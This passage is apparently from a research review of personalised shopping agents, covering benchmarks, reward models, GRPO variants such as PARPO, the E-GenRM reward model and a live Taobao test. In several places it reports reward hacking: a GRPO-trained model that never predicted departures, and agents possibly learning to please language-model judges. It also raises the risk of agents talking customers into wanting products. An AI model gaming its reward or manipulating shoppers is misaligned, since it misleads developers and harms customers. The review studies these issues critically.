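When Yu and colleagues gave GPT-5 the relevant old conversations directly, its average rose to 79%. About 15 points of its failures therefore came from difficulty finding the preferences, and the other 21 came from mistakes it made even with the right conversations. Overall, one of GPT-5's most common failures was recommending a product without checking features the customer cared about.

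Yu and colleagues also trained a model with only 4 billion parameters. Its average success rate rose from 25% to 63.5%, ahead of every other model except GPT-5. On single products it beat GPT-5 by 84% to 75%. With only 200 test tasks, the one-point difference between the two models' averages is too small to rank them reliably.

Part of the reward in this training was the share of relevant results in each search or page view. If the agent opened four old conversations and one contained the preference, that step scored 0.25. Adding these scores raised average success from 59.5% to 63.5%, but in a test of this size the gain could be due to chance. The method also requires knowing which results are relevant. Yu and colleagues knew because they had planted the preferences themselves, but a shop doesn't know which of Ben's old conversations reveals what he wants in a kettle.

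### Finding out what the customer wants

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, simulate customers who haven't yet formed some of their preferences because they know too little about the product. Their model of such a customer, CoPref, divides product features into three types:

- **Search features** need only a question. Ben can state his budget as soon as the agent asks.
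- **Experience features** need examples. Ben may discover which handle he likes only by comparing two kettles.
- **Credence features** need an explanation. Ben can't say whether he wants a limescale filter until he knows what hard water does to a kettle.

The simulated customer starts with views on a few features. He forms a view on another feature when the agent addresses it in the right way, but simply asking about a kettle's filter, for example, isn't enough. At the end, he picks one of the agent's five recommendations, using only the features he now has views on. An agent can therefore recommend the right kettle and still fail, because the customer may be unable to tell it apart from the other four.

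The researchers' benchmark, CoShop, has 100 simulated customers each for clothes, films and books. Each customer is based on a real person's records, and the only correct choice is the last item that person bought or rated highly. The agent can talk with the customer for up to five turns. The table shows how often the customer ended up with the correct item.

| Model | Clothes | Films | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
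| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 date from the winter of 2025–26 and the other three from 2025. The stronger models had more trouble learning the customer's preferences than searching for items. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the correct item 94.3% of the time when given the customer's full preferences at the start, but averaged 27.6% when it had to learn them in conversation. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% when questions alone could reveal every preference, and 27.7% when some preferences required examples or explanations.

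The models mostly asked questions and showed examples, and none of them explained technical features unprompted. GPT-5.2 asked a median of nine questions, a fifth of which only confirmed what the customer had already said. It ended 37% of its conversations after two turns. GPT-4.1 mini, an older and smaller model, typically used all five turns. Its customers formed views on more features, which may be why it did best on films and books. When Saracay and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 mini's sketchy descriptions of example products with complete ones, its average accuracy rose from 36% to 46%.

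They also gave two of the models the customer's past ratings, the simple alternative to a personalised reward. Accuracy fell for both models in all three domains. For GPT-4.1 mini, it fell from 42% to 34% on clothes and from 46% to 24% on films. The customers also ended up with views on fewer features, so the agents may have relied on the history when they should have kept talking. Adding information about a customer can therefore make an agent perform worse, though stronger models might use the history better.

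Saracay and colleagues checked CoPref's assumptions with 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. Every participant needed examples or an explanation for at least one of ten features. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after examples and 75% after explanations. But any written answer counted as a preference, so the study doesn't show that these preferences would have lasted or led to a better purchase.

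CoShop assigns features to the three types more crudely, by comparing how often a person chose a feature with how common that feature is in the catalogue. As a result, it treats a book's author as something readers can have a view on only after an explanation. This probably makes the scores for books too low.

In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026), an agent could ask a question before a purchase and receive a correction after it, and it stored what it learned as short notes. Such notes can become outdated even if the agent asks good questions. The 20 simulated shoppers had tastes in ten kinds of appliance and gadget. For each purchase, the agent chose one of three products or bought nothing. A product was right only if all three of its listed features were acceptable to the shopper, and many of the wrong products had only one unacceptable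 feature. A language model answered the agent's question, and a fixed rule determined whether the purchase was right and identified any fault.

After a learning period, the agent made new purchases without feedback. Liang and colleagues then reshuffled every shopper's tastes, repeated the learning period with the same products, and tested the agent again. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

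| What the agent could learn from | Success with the first tastes | Success after tastes changed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no memory) | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions before buying | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections after buying | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 41.3% | 70.3% |

Guessing among the four options would succeed 25% of the time. Corrections helped more than questions in both tests, and using both worked best. Success was much higher after the change even though the first notes no longer applied, and the reason is unclear. Comparisons within each column are therefore more informative than comparisons between columns.

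A parallel test with a simulated household robot shows that notes can do harm. After tastes changed, the agent that learned only from questions succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 45% for an agent with no memory. Once it had a note that someone liked herbal tea, it stopped asking what they wanted and kept bringing herbal tea.

Liang and colleagues proved a bound that explains why the two kinds of feedback work well together. Suppose the agent makes T purchases, a share γ of them are ambiguous, and the shopper's tastes change K times. On each ambiguous purchase, the agent asks k questions with m possible answers each. If the questions divide the remaining possibilities evenly, the expected number of mistakes is at most

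K + γT / mᵏ

With 100 purchases, 40 of them ambiguous, and two changes of taste, the limit is 2 + 40/4 = 12 if the agent asks one four-way question per ambiguous purchase. A second question lowers it to 4.5. More questions cannot remove the 2 that comes from changes of taste, because the agent doesn't ask when an outdated note already seems to give the answer. The proof assumes that customers answer truthfully and that their corrections reveal the right choice. The experiment was harder, since the agent could ask only one question about a product with three relevant features.

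### What agents buy when nobody states a preference

When an agent has no information about the customer, its choice depends on its own habits. Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues measured these habits in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) with a mock shop called ACES. They showed agents pages of similar products and randomly varied each product's position, price, rating and badges. They then estimated a weight for each feature, using a version of the Bradley–Terry formula that handles more than two options.

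The weights differed greatly between models. An "Overall Pick" badge from the shop raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to 24% with Claude Sonnet 4, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "sponsored" label lowered the chance from 10% to 8–9%. Moving a product from the second row to the first offset roughly a doubling of its price with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, but only a 17% price increase with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

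These weights imply that if the $22 and $48 kettles differed only in price, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 would by default pick the cheaper one about 78% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 85%. That would suit Ana better than Ben. But if the $48 kettle were rated 0.2 stars higher, GPT-4.1 would pick it 60% of the time, whoever the customer was.

Telling the agents to ignore position hardly reduced its effect. Also telling them to put price first made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the badge, though position still mattered. A stated preference can therefore override some of an agent's tendencies but not all.

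The figures above come from 2025 models. Besbes and colleagues have since studied newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and report that position effects remain strong and that a model update can drastically change which products sell. *Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared 7,000 sessions by five models with records of human shoppers. The agents looked at more products than people did, and a low rank did less to reduce a product's chance of being inspected than it did with people. Unlike people, the agents were least likely to inspect products in the middle of the list. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also found strong biases in separate consumer-choice experiments.

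Such habits can distort tests of personalisation. An agent that favours cheap products will seem to follow Ana's preferences but not Ben's, even if it uses neither profile. Researchers can check for this by giving the agent the same request and products with opposite profiles, then counting how often its purchase changes to match the profile. Liang and colleagues' design comes close to this check, because the products in the second learning period stay the same while the right answers change.

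### What a simulated customer cannot show

The simulated Ben's hidden profile is a text, so all his tastes can be put into words. The tests therefore assume that real people's tastes can be too, and cannot show whether this is true. They may also make asking customers about their tastes look more useful than it is in a real shop.

CoShop goes furthest towards solving this problem, because its customers can't state some preferences until they have seen an example or heard an explanation. But the target item still fixes each preference in advance, as an entry in a product database. Experiments on people suggest that the way an agent describes a limescale filter could change whether Ben wants one. In CoShop, a fair explanation and a sales pitch would reveal the same preference, so the benchmark can't detect an agent that talks customers into wanting things.

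Simulated customers are also unusually consistent. Yu and colleagues removed conflicting preferences from the customers' histories, and CoPref's customers never forget or revise a view. In Liang and colleagues' test, a product has to match on three features. If an agent asks about all three and each answer reflects the customer's real taste 90% of the time, all three answers are right only 73% of the time. With answers that are right 80% of the time, the figure falls to 51%. An agent that does well with a perfectly consistent customer could therefore do much worse with a real one, especially if it stores every answer as a fact.

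The profiles also seem too relevant to the purchase. In *ShopSimulator* and *Shopping Companion*, researchers started with a product and derived preferences that point to it. Ben's real history contains a blender, some gifts and hundreds of purchases that have nothing to do with kettles. But tests with one correct product can be too strict, because someone who bought a particular sweater might have been just as happy with another. CoShop's 56% therefore doesn't measure the share of customers the agent would have satisfied.

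Wang and colleagues compared their simulated shopper with expert annotators playing the same part in 20 conversations. Success rates were identical for three of four models and about three points apart for the fourth. This suggests that a language model can play a shopper about as well as a person can. It does not show that real shoppers behave the same way, because the annotators were not buying for themselves. Nobody in any of these tests received the product, so the tests did not measure whether a customer would have kept it.

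## Training agents on a personalised reward

Training an agent on a personalised reward can change how it searches, what it asks and when it stops looking, whereas using the reward model only to pick among finished baskets leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. But GRPO, the usual training method in this research, scores each attempt relative to others, and this comparison can be misleading when the attempts are for different people.

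### Why a shared average misleads GRPO

Bradley–Terry training determines only the differences between one person's rewards, so Ana's scores and Ben's can be at different levels. If an agent makes three attempts for each of them, the reward model might give Ben's attempts lower scores for this reason alone.

| Attempt | Reward | Adjusted score, shared average | Adjusted score, own average |
|---|---|---|---|
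| Ana: $22 kettle, fast delivery | 0.9 | +1.33 | +1.22 |
| Ana: $22 kettle, slow delivery | 0.8 | +0.95 | 0 |
| Ana: $48 kettle | 0.7 | +0.57 | −1.22 |
| Ben: $48 kettle, fast delivery | 0.4 | −0.57 | +1.22 |
| Ben: $48 kettle, slow delivery | 0.3 | −0.95 | 0 |
| Ben: $22 kettle | 0.2 | −1.33 | −1.22 |

The six rewards have an average of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.26. If GRPO uses these figures for both users, it reinforces even Ana's worst attempt, in which the agent bought a kettle she doesn't want, and discourages all of Ben's attempts, including the best one.

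If the prompt identifies the user, the damage is smaller than it looks in the table. A policy can't make all its options less likely at once, because their probabilities add up to 1. Over many attempts, a penalty on everything the agent does for Ben therefore cancels out, and only the differences between the attempts for him matter. With a few attempts per update, though, the penalty adds a lot of noise. The shared standard deviation also shrinks the gap between the best and middle attempts for Ben from 1.22 to 0.38, which slows learning and doesn't cancel out. Here it does the same to the gap for Ana, but if her scores varied much more than Ben's, the attempts for her would dominate the training.

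Zhang and colleagues, at Alibaba and the University of Science and Technology of China, analyse this problem in *From Correctness to Preference*, published in May 2026. They prove a bound on the error in the adjusted scores when a developer pools rewards across users, with one part for the wrong average and one for the wrong spread. Standard GRPO compares attempts at a single prompt, so if that prompt contains Ben's profile, every attempt in the group is for Ben and his low scores do no harm. The problem in the table arises when developers group attempts by request alone, or use one average for a whole batch of users.

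### How PARPO separates task quality from taste

Zhang and colleagues train agents with Personalized Anchor Reward-Decoupled Policy Optimization (PARPO), which gives each attempt two rewards. One measures general quality, such as whether the agent completed the task and used its tools correctly. The other measures how well the attempt suits the user.

PARPO adjusts the quality reward as GRPO does. For the personal reward, it keeps a running average m and a running variance v for each user, which together form the user's anchor. After each batch, it updates them:

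new m = ρ × old m + (1 − ρ) × average of the user's latest rewards

new v = ρ × old v + (1 − ρ) × variance of the user's latest rewards

A ρ close to 1 makes the anchor change slowly. PARPO then calculates:

baseline = the larger of the group's average and m − γ√v

personal advantage = (personal reward − baseline) / √v

total advantage = w₁ × quality advantage + w₂ × personal advantage

Suppose Ben's personal rewards have averaged 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and γ is 1. The second candidate for the baseline is then 0.25. His three latest attempts average 0.3, so 0.3 becomes the baseline. If the agent searched well in the second attempt and clumsily in the other two, equal weights of ½ give these results:

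| Ben's attempt | Quality reward | Personal reward | Quality advantage | Personal advantage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $48 kettle, fast delivery | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.71 | +1 | +0.15 |
| $48 kettle, slow delivery | 0.9 | 0.3 | +1.41 | 0 | +0.71 |
| $22 kettle | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.71 | −1 | −0.85 |

Training would reinforce both purchases of the quiet kettle, and the well-conducted search most of all.

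The anchor can only raise the baseline, because the baseline is the larger of two numbers, one of which is the group's average. Zhang and colleagues say the anchor stops the baseline from drifting too far above a user's usual level, but it can't do this for users like Ben. In a group that mixed Ana's attempts with Ben's, his baseline would stay at 0.55 and his best attempt would still count as a failure. The anchor would correct Ana's scores by raising her baseline towards her own higher average. The paper's main theorem about anchors avoids this problem by assuming that the baseline depends only on the anchor. The error in a user's adjusted score is then at most the sum of the anchor's error and a safety margin, divided by the user's spread.

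Scaling the two rewards separately keeps the one with the larger spread from dominating, but it also changes the trade-off between them. *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (2026), a study in control theory, proves that separate scaling departs from the developer's chosen weights unless the objectives have equal spreads. In Ben's example, an extra 0.1 of personal reward adds 0.50 to the total, while an extra 0.1 of quality adds only 0.35, despite the equal weights. These values also shift during training as the spreads change. This matters less if the raw scales were arbitrary, as a Bradley–Terry reward's is, but w₁ and w₂ still don't set a fixed trade-off between the rewards.

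A weighted sum also lets a high score for taste make up for a failed task, such as sending a quiet kettle to the wrong address. *ChatShopBuddy* (Cheng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) trained a shopping agent with a generic reward that prevents this. An answer must first pass checks that its products are relevant and its descriptions accurate. It can then earn credit for clear structure and useful comparisons, and after that for efficiency. This reward does not depend on who the customer is, but a developer could add a personal reward that counts only once an answer has passed the same first checks.

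### The reward model behind PARPO

PARPO's personal reward comes partly from a language-model judge and partly from a neural reward model, which Zhang and colleagues train in two stages. In the first, a text encoder turns each part of a user's written profile, such as shopping or travel preferences, into a vector. The model learns how much weight to give each vector and combines them into a single profile vector, which the system can use for people with little recorded behaviour.

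In the second stage, LightGCN learns user and item vectors. Two small networks then turn each user's vector into an interest vector and a conformity vector, following the idea in DICE. The model is supposed to learn interest mainly from less popular items and conformity mainly from popular ones. A penalty discourages the two vectors from overlapping, and the model learns how to combine them.

To score an action that no customer has seen, the system finds known items with similar descriptions and averages their vectors, giving more weight to closer matches. It then averages the result with a vector computed from the action's own text. The score is the dot product of this vector and the user's combined vector. For "buy the quiet $48 kettle", the score would draw on how people like Ben responded to similar products. Ben's request is not a separate input, so the language-model judge has to detect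 when he asks for something outside his usual taste.

Zhang and colleagues caution that having two branches does not guarantee a true separation of personal taste from popularity or group influence, and that the overlap penalty is not evidence of one. Their published formula gives further reason for doubt because it adds the popularity weight to the training loss as a separate term, which depends on the item but on nothing the model can adjust. Such a term changes the size of the loss but not what the model learns. Unless the code differs from the formula, the interest and conformity branches therefore learn from the same signal, and only the overlap penalty pushes them apart.

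The full system also has a memory of skills, which are procedures that worked in earlier tasks. It links skills to users, tools and situations, and puts the most relevant ones in the agent's prompt. This is a form of prompting, so its effect needs to be measured separately from that of the reward.

### Results, and how much came from the reward

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on three sets of tasks. ETAPP is a public benchmark in which an assistant helps 16 fictional people with tasks such as scheduling, email and shopping. ETAPP-Hard, which they built, contains tasks that require several kinds of tool and some inference about what the user wants. In SJAgent, the agent advises merchants on 1688, a Chinese wholesale site, about which products to sell, so this set tests business advice rather than buying for a shopper.

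The table shows overall scores from 0 to 1 for trained models with 8 billion parameters and for two untrained commercial models that are now several generations old. SkillRL is an earlier training method that also reuses skills.

| Test | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | GRPO | SkillRL | PARPO with its reward model and memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETAPP | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| ETAPP-Hard | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
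| SJAgent | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

The gains are consistent, but not all of them are in personalisation. One of the five SJAgent scores measures how well the advice fits the merchant's profile, from 0 to 4. The untrained GPT-4o scored 3.89 on it, and PARPO only 3.14. PARPO scored higher overall mostly because it grounded its claims in real data, a measure on which it scored 3.41 and GPT-4o scored 1.00.

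ETAPP-Hard also provides little evidence about new customers or new kinds of request. Zhang and colleagues wrote 200 instructions, paired each with all 16 people, and split the 3,200 combinations at random into training and test sets. Nearly every test instruction would therefore have appeared in training with other users, and the test users also appeared in training.

Results for a smaller model on ETAPP help to separate the training method from the memory:

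| Model with 4 billion parameters | GRPO | PARPO |
|---|---|---|
| Without skill memory | 0.673 | 0.701 |
| With skill memory | 0.723 | 0.771 |

Adding the memory to GRPO raised the score by 0.050, while switching from GRPO to PARPO without the memory raised it by 0.028. Making both changes raised it by 0.098, so each helped more when combined with the other. The comparison is approximate because the plain GRPO agent was trained with ETAPP's own personalisation score but apparently without the neural reward model.

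The neural reward model contributed surprisingly little. Removing it lowered the score only from 0.771 to 0.760, compared with 0.721 when Zhang and colleagues removed the whole personal reward. Most of the benefit of rewarding personalisation must therefore have come from the language-model judge, which reads the user's profile. Removing only the interest branch or only the conformity branch lowered the score to about 0.72, which was apparently worse than removing the whole neural reward model, though chance differences between training runs may explain part of this result. The anchor seems to matter more than the neural reward model, since a version with separate rewards but no anchor scored 0.725.

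All these scores come from language-model judges, and the training rewards relied on similar judgments. The agents may therefore have partly learned to produce what such judges score highly, a risk that Rezk and colleagues' title experiment demonstrated. To address this, Zhang and colleagues also asked 15 experts to rate anonymous answers to 20 ETAPP tasks. On average, the experts preferred PARPO to SkillRL, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its lead was largest in relevance to the user. Ratings from four newer language models agreed with this ranking. But the experts were judging what would suit fictional people, and 20 tasks is a small sample.

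It is hard to isolate how well an agent matches a user's taste in such comparisons. In one example, a fictional blogger asked for cheaper alternatives to the things in her shopping cart. PARPO's agent listed items from the cart and suggested replacements, including a $49.99 smart speaker in place of a $129.99 one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet said it hadn't seen the cart and asked what was in it. PARPO's answer was clearly more useful, but much of its advantage came from opening the cart.

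### Comparing users with the history of their group

An anchor for every customer suits a benchmark with 16 users who appear again and again. A shop with millions of customers would have few training attempts for most of them, so its anchors would be unreliable. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, instead keep one history for each group of similar users. Their method, Personalized GRPO, calculates

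advantage = (reward − average of the preference group's past rewards) / standard deviation of those rewards

Suppose past rewards in Ben's group average 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Measured against that history, his rewards of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 become +1.5, +0.5 and −0.5. GRPO would compare the three rewards only with each other and give +1.22, 0 and −1.22. The middle attempt gets a positive score when the history is used because it was better than usual for people like him. The history also provides a training signal when every attempt earns the same reward, while GRPO would provide none.

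This can create the same problem with requests that GRPO has with users. If Ben asks for something unusually hard to find and the agent's three attempts score 0.2, 0.1 and 0, all three fall below his group's average, so the method discourages even the best one. This effect, too, should average out over many attempts.

Wang and colleagues' own analysis identifies another bias, which arises even when all the attempts in a GRPO group are for one person. They describe a reward as

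reward = a × quality of the attempt + b + random noise

where a measures how strongly this kind of user responds to quality and b is the user's general level. Subtracting the group's average removes b but not the effect of a. Say quality and noise both have a standard deviation of 1. If a is 3, an attempt one standard deviation better than average earns an extra 0.95 after adjustment. If a is 0.5, it earns only 0.45, and most of the variation is noise. Dividing by a historical standard deviation would not fix this, because the past rewards contain the same noise. A user whose feedback is erratic still teaches the agent less.

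On MovieLens, the model had to pick the next film a person watched from four options. It was right 65.8% of the time when trained with Personalized GRPO and 63.8% with GRPO. Wang and colleagues tested whether the grouping mattered by putting all users in one group, and then by assigning them to ten groups at random. Neither version did as well in training as ten groups of similar people, which is evidence that the gain does not come only from keeping a history.

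The "preference groups" contained little information about preferences, though. Wang and colleagues grouped people by age, gender and occupation for films, and grouped book reviews by star rating without identifying the reviewers. The gains in generated text were mostly small. On book reviews, for example, word overlap with the real review rose from 0.608 to 0.614 for the larger model. A language-model judge preferred Personalized GRPO's text for every group, but no person rated it.

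### Copying a shopper and serving one

The film task rewards a model for predicting what somebody did, and shopping researchers have applied the same idea to every click. For *OPeRA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) recorded 692 Amazon shopping sessions by 51 people, who installed a browser extension and shopped normally for four weeks. The participants also answered questions about their background, personality and shopping habits, as well as occasional pop-up questions about why they had just done something. The extension did not record checkout pages, so the researchers inferred purchases from clicks on buttons such as "buy now".

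Describing the shopper in the prompt did not help language models predict their next action. GPT-4.1 predicted 21.5% of actions exactly with the description and 22.1% without it. In *Customer-R1*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), largely the same team, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the task, using a cleaned version of the data with 527 sessions from 49 people. The model receives a description of the shopper, the session so far and the current page. It writes a reason for the next action and then the action itself, and earns a reward only if the action exactly matches what the person did.

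| Training | Next actions predicted exactly |
|---|---|
| None | 7.3% |
| GRPO only | 24.7% |
| Imitation of recorded actions | 35.1% |
| Imitation, then GRPO | 39.6% |
| The same, without a description of the shopper | 37.8% |
| Imitation, then GRPO, but with another shopper's description | 28.9% |

Giving the model the right description of a shopper added less than two points, and giving it the wrong one took away almost nine. The right description helped more in predicting whether a session would end in a purchase or with the shopper leaving. The model scored 79 with the description and 60 without it, on a measure that combines false alarms and missed cases and where 100 is perfect. With only 49 shoppers, the description may help partly by identifying someone whose habits the model has already learned, if the same people appear in the training and test data.

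The model trained only with GRPO never predicted that a shopper would leave, although 40 of the 902 test actions were departures. Wang and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which the model favours frequent, simple actions. The reward sizes would also have encouraged the model to avoid predicting departures. A correctly predicted departure earned 1 point, while most kinds of correctly predicted click earned 1,000, and a wrong click carried no penalty in this version. Predicting a click with just over a 0.1% chance of being right therefore had a higher expected reward than predicting a departure that was certain to be right. Imitation training before GRPO largely solved the problem.

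A perfect copy of Ben would still be a poor shopping agent. It would earn full reward for choosing the loud blender, because he chose it, and none for finding a quieter one he had missed. It would also copy his detours and his tendency to click on whatever is at the top of the page. In the Amazon data used in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025), 86% of 31,865 sessions ended without a purchase. A faithful imitator would leave without buying just as often, even when its customer had asked it to buy something. Models such as Customer-R1 are better suited to playing the customer in tests of other agents, where human mistakes make the test more realistic.

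Imitation can nevertheless prepare an agent to learn from results later. In their ShopSimulator experiments, Wang and colleagues found that copying successful runs taught a model the steps of shopping but was less effective at teaching it to use a customer's preferences. When the request included a customer profile and required no conversation, GRPO alone beat imitation alone by about eight percentage points. GRPO's reward depended only on the final purchase, so the agent could work out its own steps.

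*Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) gives the agent a real customer's profile and rewards it for recommending the product that the customer went on to buy. The agent does not have to copy each click, but it is still rewarded as if customers want what they bought. The training data also contain only sessions that ended in a purchase, so they include no examples of customers who were right to buy nothing. The sessions come from shopping agents already in use, so an earlier agent's recommendations may have influenced the purchases that the new agent learns to predict. *E-GenRM* (2026), a reward model for Taobao's shopping agent, reduces this last problem by learning from shopping across the whole app.

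## Personalised rewards in live services

A shopping agent's logs show only part of what customers might want from it. People learn what the agent can do and ask for that, so the logs mostly contain familiar requests and known failures. Taobao researchers therefore trained the reward model in *E-GenRM* on how people shop in the rest of the app. In November 2026 they reported using this model to train an agent, which they then tested on real customers. They published results at each stage, so we can estimate how much of the improvement came from matching personal taste.

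### Turning shopping records into conversations

The researchers collected a month of behaviour, covering more than 120 types of events, including searches, product comparisons and purchases. They grouped these events into shopping tasks, each of which had a consistent aim and ended in a purchase. The average task covered 162 events over 3.8 sessions.

A language model then rewrote each task as a conversation with an agent. The customer's actions became requests, and whatever the app displayed became the agent's replies. If Ben looked at three kettles side by side, he would ask the agent in the conversation how they differ. Working backwards from the purchase, the researchers found an average of 4.6 points per task where an agent would have had to respond.

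The researchers built a pair of responses for each of these points. The better response fits what the customer went on to do. The worse one usually has a single deliberate flaw, such as a wrong product fact, a forgotten preference or a recommendation made when the agent should have asked a question. At the final recommendation, the pair is the product the customer bought and a similar one they considered but turned down, which makes these pairs unusually informative. Reviewers with e-commerce expertise checked 500 of the rewritten points and approved 94.2%.

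The records cover only a month, which is too short to infer much about lasting tastes. The researchers treat a customer's aim as specific to the task and liable to change between sessions. The data would not include the blender that Ben returned last year, but would include his repeated clicks on quiet kettles this week.

### A rubric for each decision

Like P-GenRM, E-GenRM writes a weighted rubric before scoring. It then scores both responses on every criterion, giving a reason for each score and citing evidence from the customer's request, their history or the product data. A fixed calculation combines the weighted scores, so the verdict always follows from the rubric. The model learns to prioritise the customer's current request when it conflicts with their history.

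Training has three stages. E-GenRM first imitates 4,492 evaluations written by a larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers kept only evaluations that reached the right verdict and agreed with the product facts. The model then practises with GRPO on 1,503 decisions by other customers, for which it receives

reward = reward for the right verdict + 0.25 × average support for its claims

GPT-5.6 Sol checks the claims about each response under each criterion and scores them 1 if the evidence supports them, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the right verdict earns 1, and E-GenRM correctly picks the quiet kettle using two criteria, noise and price. If the evidence supports all of E-GenRM's claims except the one about the loud kettle's noise, the average support is 0.75 and the total reward is 1.19. A wrong verdict with perfect evidence would earn 0.25.

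The last stage concentrates on personal taste. Its 747 examples combine ordinary ones with 135 hard pairs, in which both options meet the customer's stated requirements and differ only in matters of preference, such as material, style or brand. The researchers selected pairs on which about half of the larger model's judgments contradicted the customer's choice, and pairs with nearly equal total scores. This is a sensible way to find differences in taste, but it may also select purchases made for other reasons. If Ben chose one of two equally quiet kettles because it was on sale, a judge without information about the sale would have trouble predicting his choice.

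### How well E-GenRM predicts the better response

The researchers tested E-GenRM on 373 decisions by 231 customers who were not in the training data. Two e-commerce experts picked the better response in each pair, with a third settling disagreements. The experts could see what the customer did next, so their labels are not independent of the purchase. A judge had to pick the better response whichever one came first, so random guessing would score about 25%. Order makes no difference for models that score each response separately, so guessing would score 50%.

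| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry model with 27 billion parameters, trained on the same shopping pairs | 66.22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with its best prompt | 75.07% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, a ready-made reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.94% |
| E-GenRM with 9 billion parameters | 78.82% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash with one rubric for all decisions | 80.43% |
| E-GenRM with 27 billion parameters | 82.57% |
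| The same, with product look-up | 87.40% |

E-GenRM's 16-point lead over the Bradley–Terry model is not strong evidence for personalisation, because both models learned from the same customers' choices. The main difference is that E-GenRM writes a rubric first, while the Bradley–Terry model outputs a single number. Even the rubric's benefit is hard to measure from this comparison, because a few thousand shopping pairs were probably too few to train a good single-number scorer from scratch. The much smaller Skywork model also outputs a single number, and it beat the Bradley–Terry model by almost 11 points without any training on Taobao's data.

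Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general model, is a more demanding comparison. It used the same criteria for every customer but could apply them to each customer's history. E-GenRM beat it by eight decisions out of 373, a lead that could be due to chance. When E-GenRM could look up products, its lead grew to 26 decisions, but Gemini didn't have the look-up tools.

Those tools search a product encyclopedia and customer reviews. They let the reward model find out which kettles are quiet, for example, when knowing that Ben wants a quiet one isn't enough. Training taught E-GenRM to use the tools only when it lacked a decisive fact, which cut the share of evaluations with a search from 96% to 22% and slightly raised accuracy. Access to the tools raised the trained model's accuracy by four points.

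Training on the hard pairs also helped. The 9-billion-parameter E-GenRM scored 5.09 points higher, or 19 more correct decisions, than a version that continued ordinary training instead. This is the most direct evidence that learning about personal taste improved the reward model, but the benchmark gives no separate score for decisions that depend only on taste, so the 19 may include other kinds. The hard pairs were also unusually difficult, and practice on difficult examples might have helped even without personal taste.

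The same stage made E-GenRM's rubrics less like the larger model's reference rubrics. The share of reference criteria their wording recovered was 6.27 points lower than with ordinary training. The researchers suggest that the model was exploring useful criteria that the larger model had missed. It might also have found criteria that predict purchases without describing what the customer cares about. A reader can't tell which happened from a criterion such as "prefers matt white".

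### Training the Taobao agent

The researchers used the 27-billion-parameter E-GenRM to train a Taobao shopping agent that handles more than 100,000 queries a day. They tried both GRPO and a method called Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Here E-GenRM decided which response in each pair was better. DPO minimises

−log σ(β × [log(new/old probability of the preferred response) − log(new/old probability of the rejected response)])

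This is the Bradley–Terry loss, with the reward replaced by how much more likely the response has become since training began. Suppose the agent starts with a 0.2 probability of recommending the quiet kettle to Ben and a 0.5 probability of recommending the cheap one. If training changes these to 0.4 and 0.3, the difference in brackets is 0.69 − (−0.51) = 1.20. With β = 1, the formula now gives the quiet kettle a 77% chance of being preferred, up from 50% at the start.

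For comparison, the researchers trained other copies of the agent with a general judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which they had calibrated against experts' opinions. A separate evaluation model scored all the agents from 0 to 1.

| Training | Source of the reward | Product suitability | Response quality | Personalisation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.693 | 0.781 | 0.486 | 0.653 |
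| GRPO | General judge | 0.759 | 0.858 | 0.528 | 0.715 |
| GRPO | E-GenRM | 0.777 | 0.879 | 0.529 | 0.728 |
| DPO | General judge | 0.760 | 0.806 | 0.493 | 0.686 |
| DPO | E-GenRM | 0.747 | 0.864 | 0.505 | 0.705 |

Under GRPO, training with E-GenRM raised the personalisation score by 0.043, compared with 0.042 for the general judge. E-GenRM's overall lead of 0.013 therefore came almost entirely from more suitable products and better responses. Under DPO, E-GenRM's lead in personalisation was somewhat larger, at 0.012, but its products were less suitable.

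The general judge may also have read each customer's history, as the prompted judges did in the benchmark. That would make it a personalised reward too, so these figures do not show that personalised rewards are useless. The table would instead suggest that a trained scorer and a prompted one are about equally good at teaching an agent to personalise. To measure what the history contributed, the researchers would have had to train another agent with a judge that wasn't given it.

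### The live test on Taobao

The researchers then ran an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and compares the results. For 14 days, one group on Taobao used a shopping agent trained with E-GenRM.

| Measure | Change relative to the control group | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Effective assistance rate | +1.39 percentage points | 0.0433 |
| Satisfaction rate | +2.33 percentage points | 0.0082 |
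| Product-card coverage | +7.47 percentage points | 0.0067 |
| Time within which 99% of responses arrive | −17.88% | Not given |

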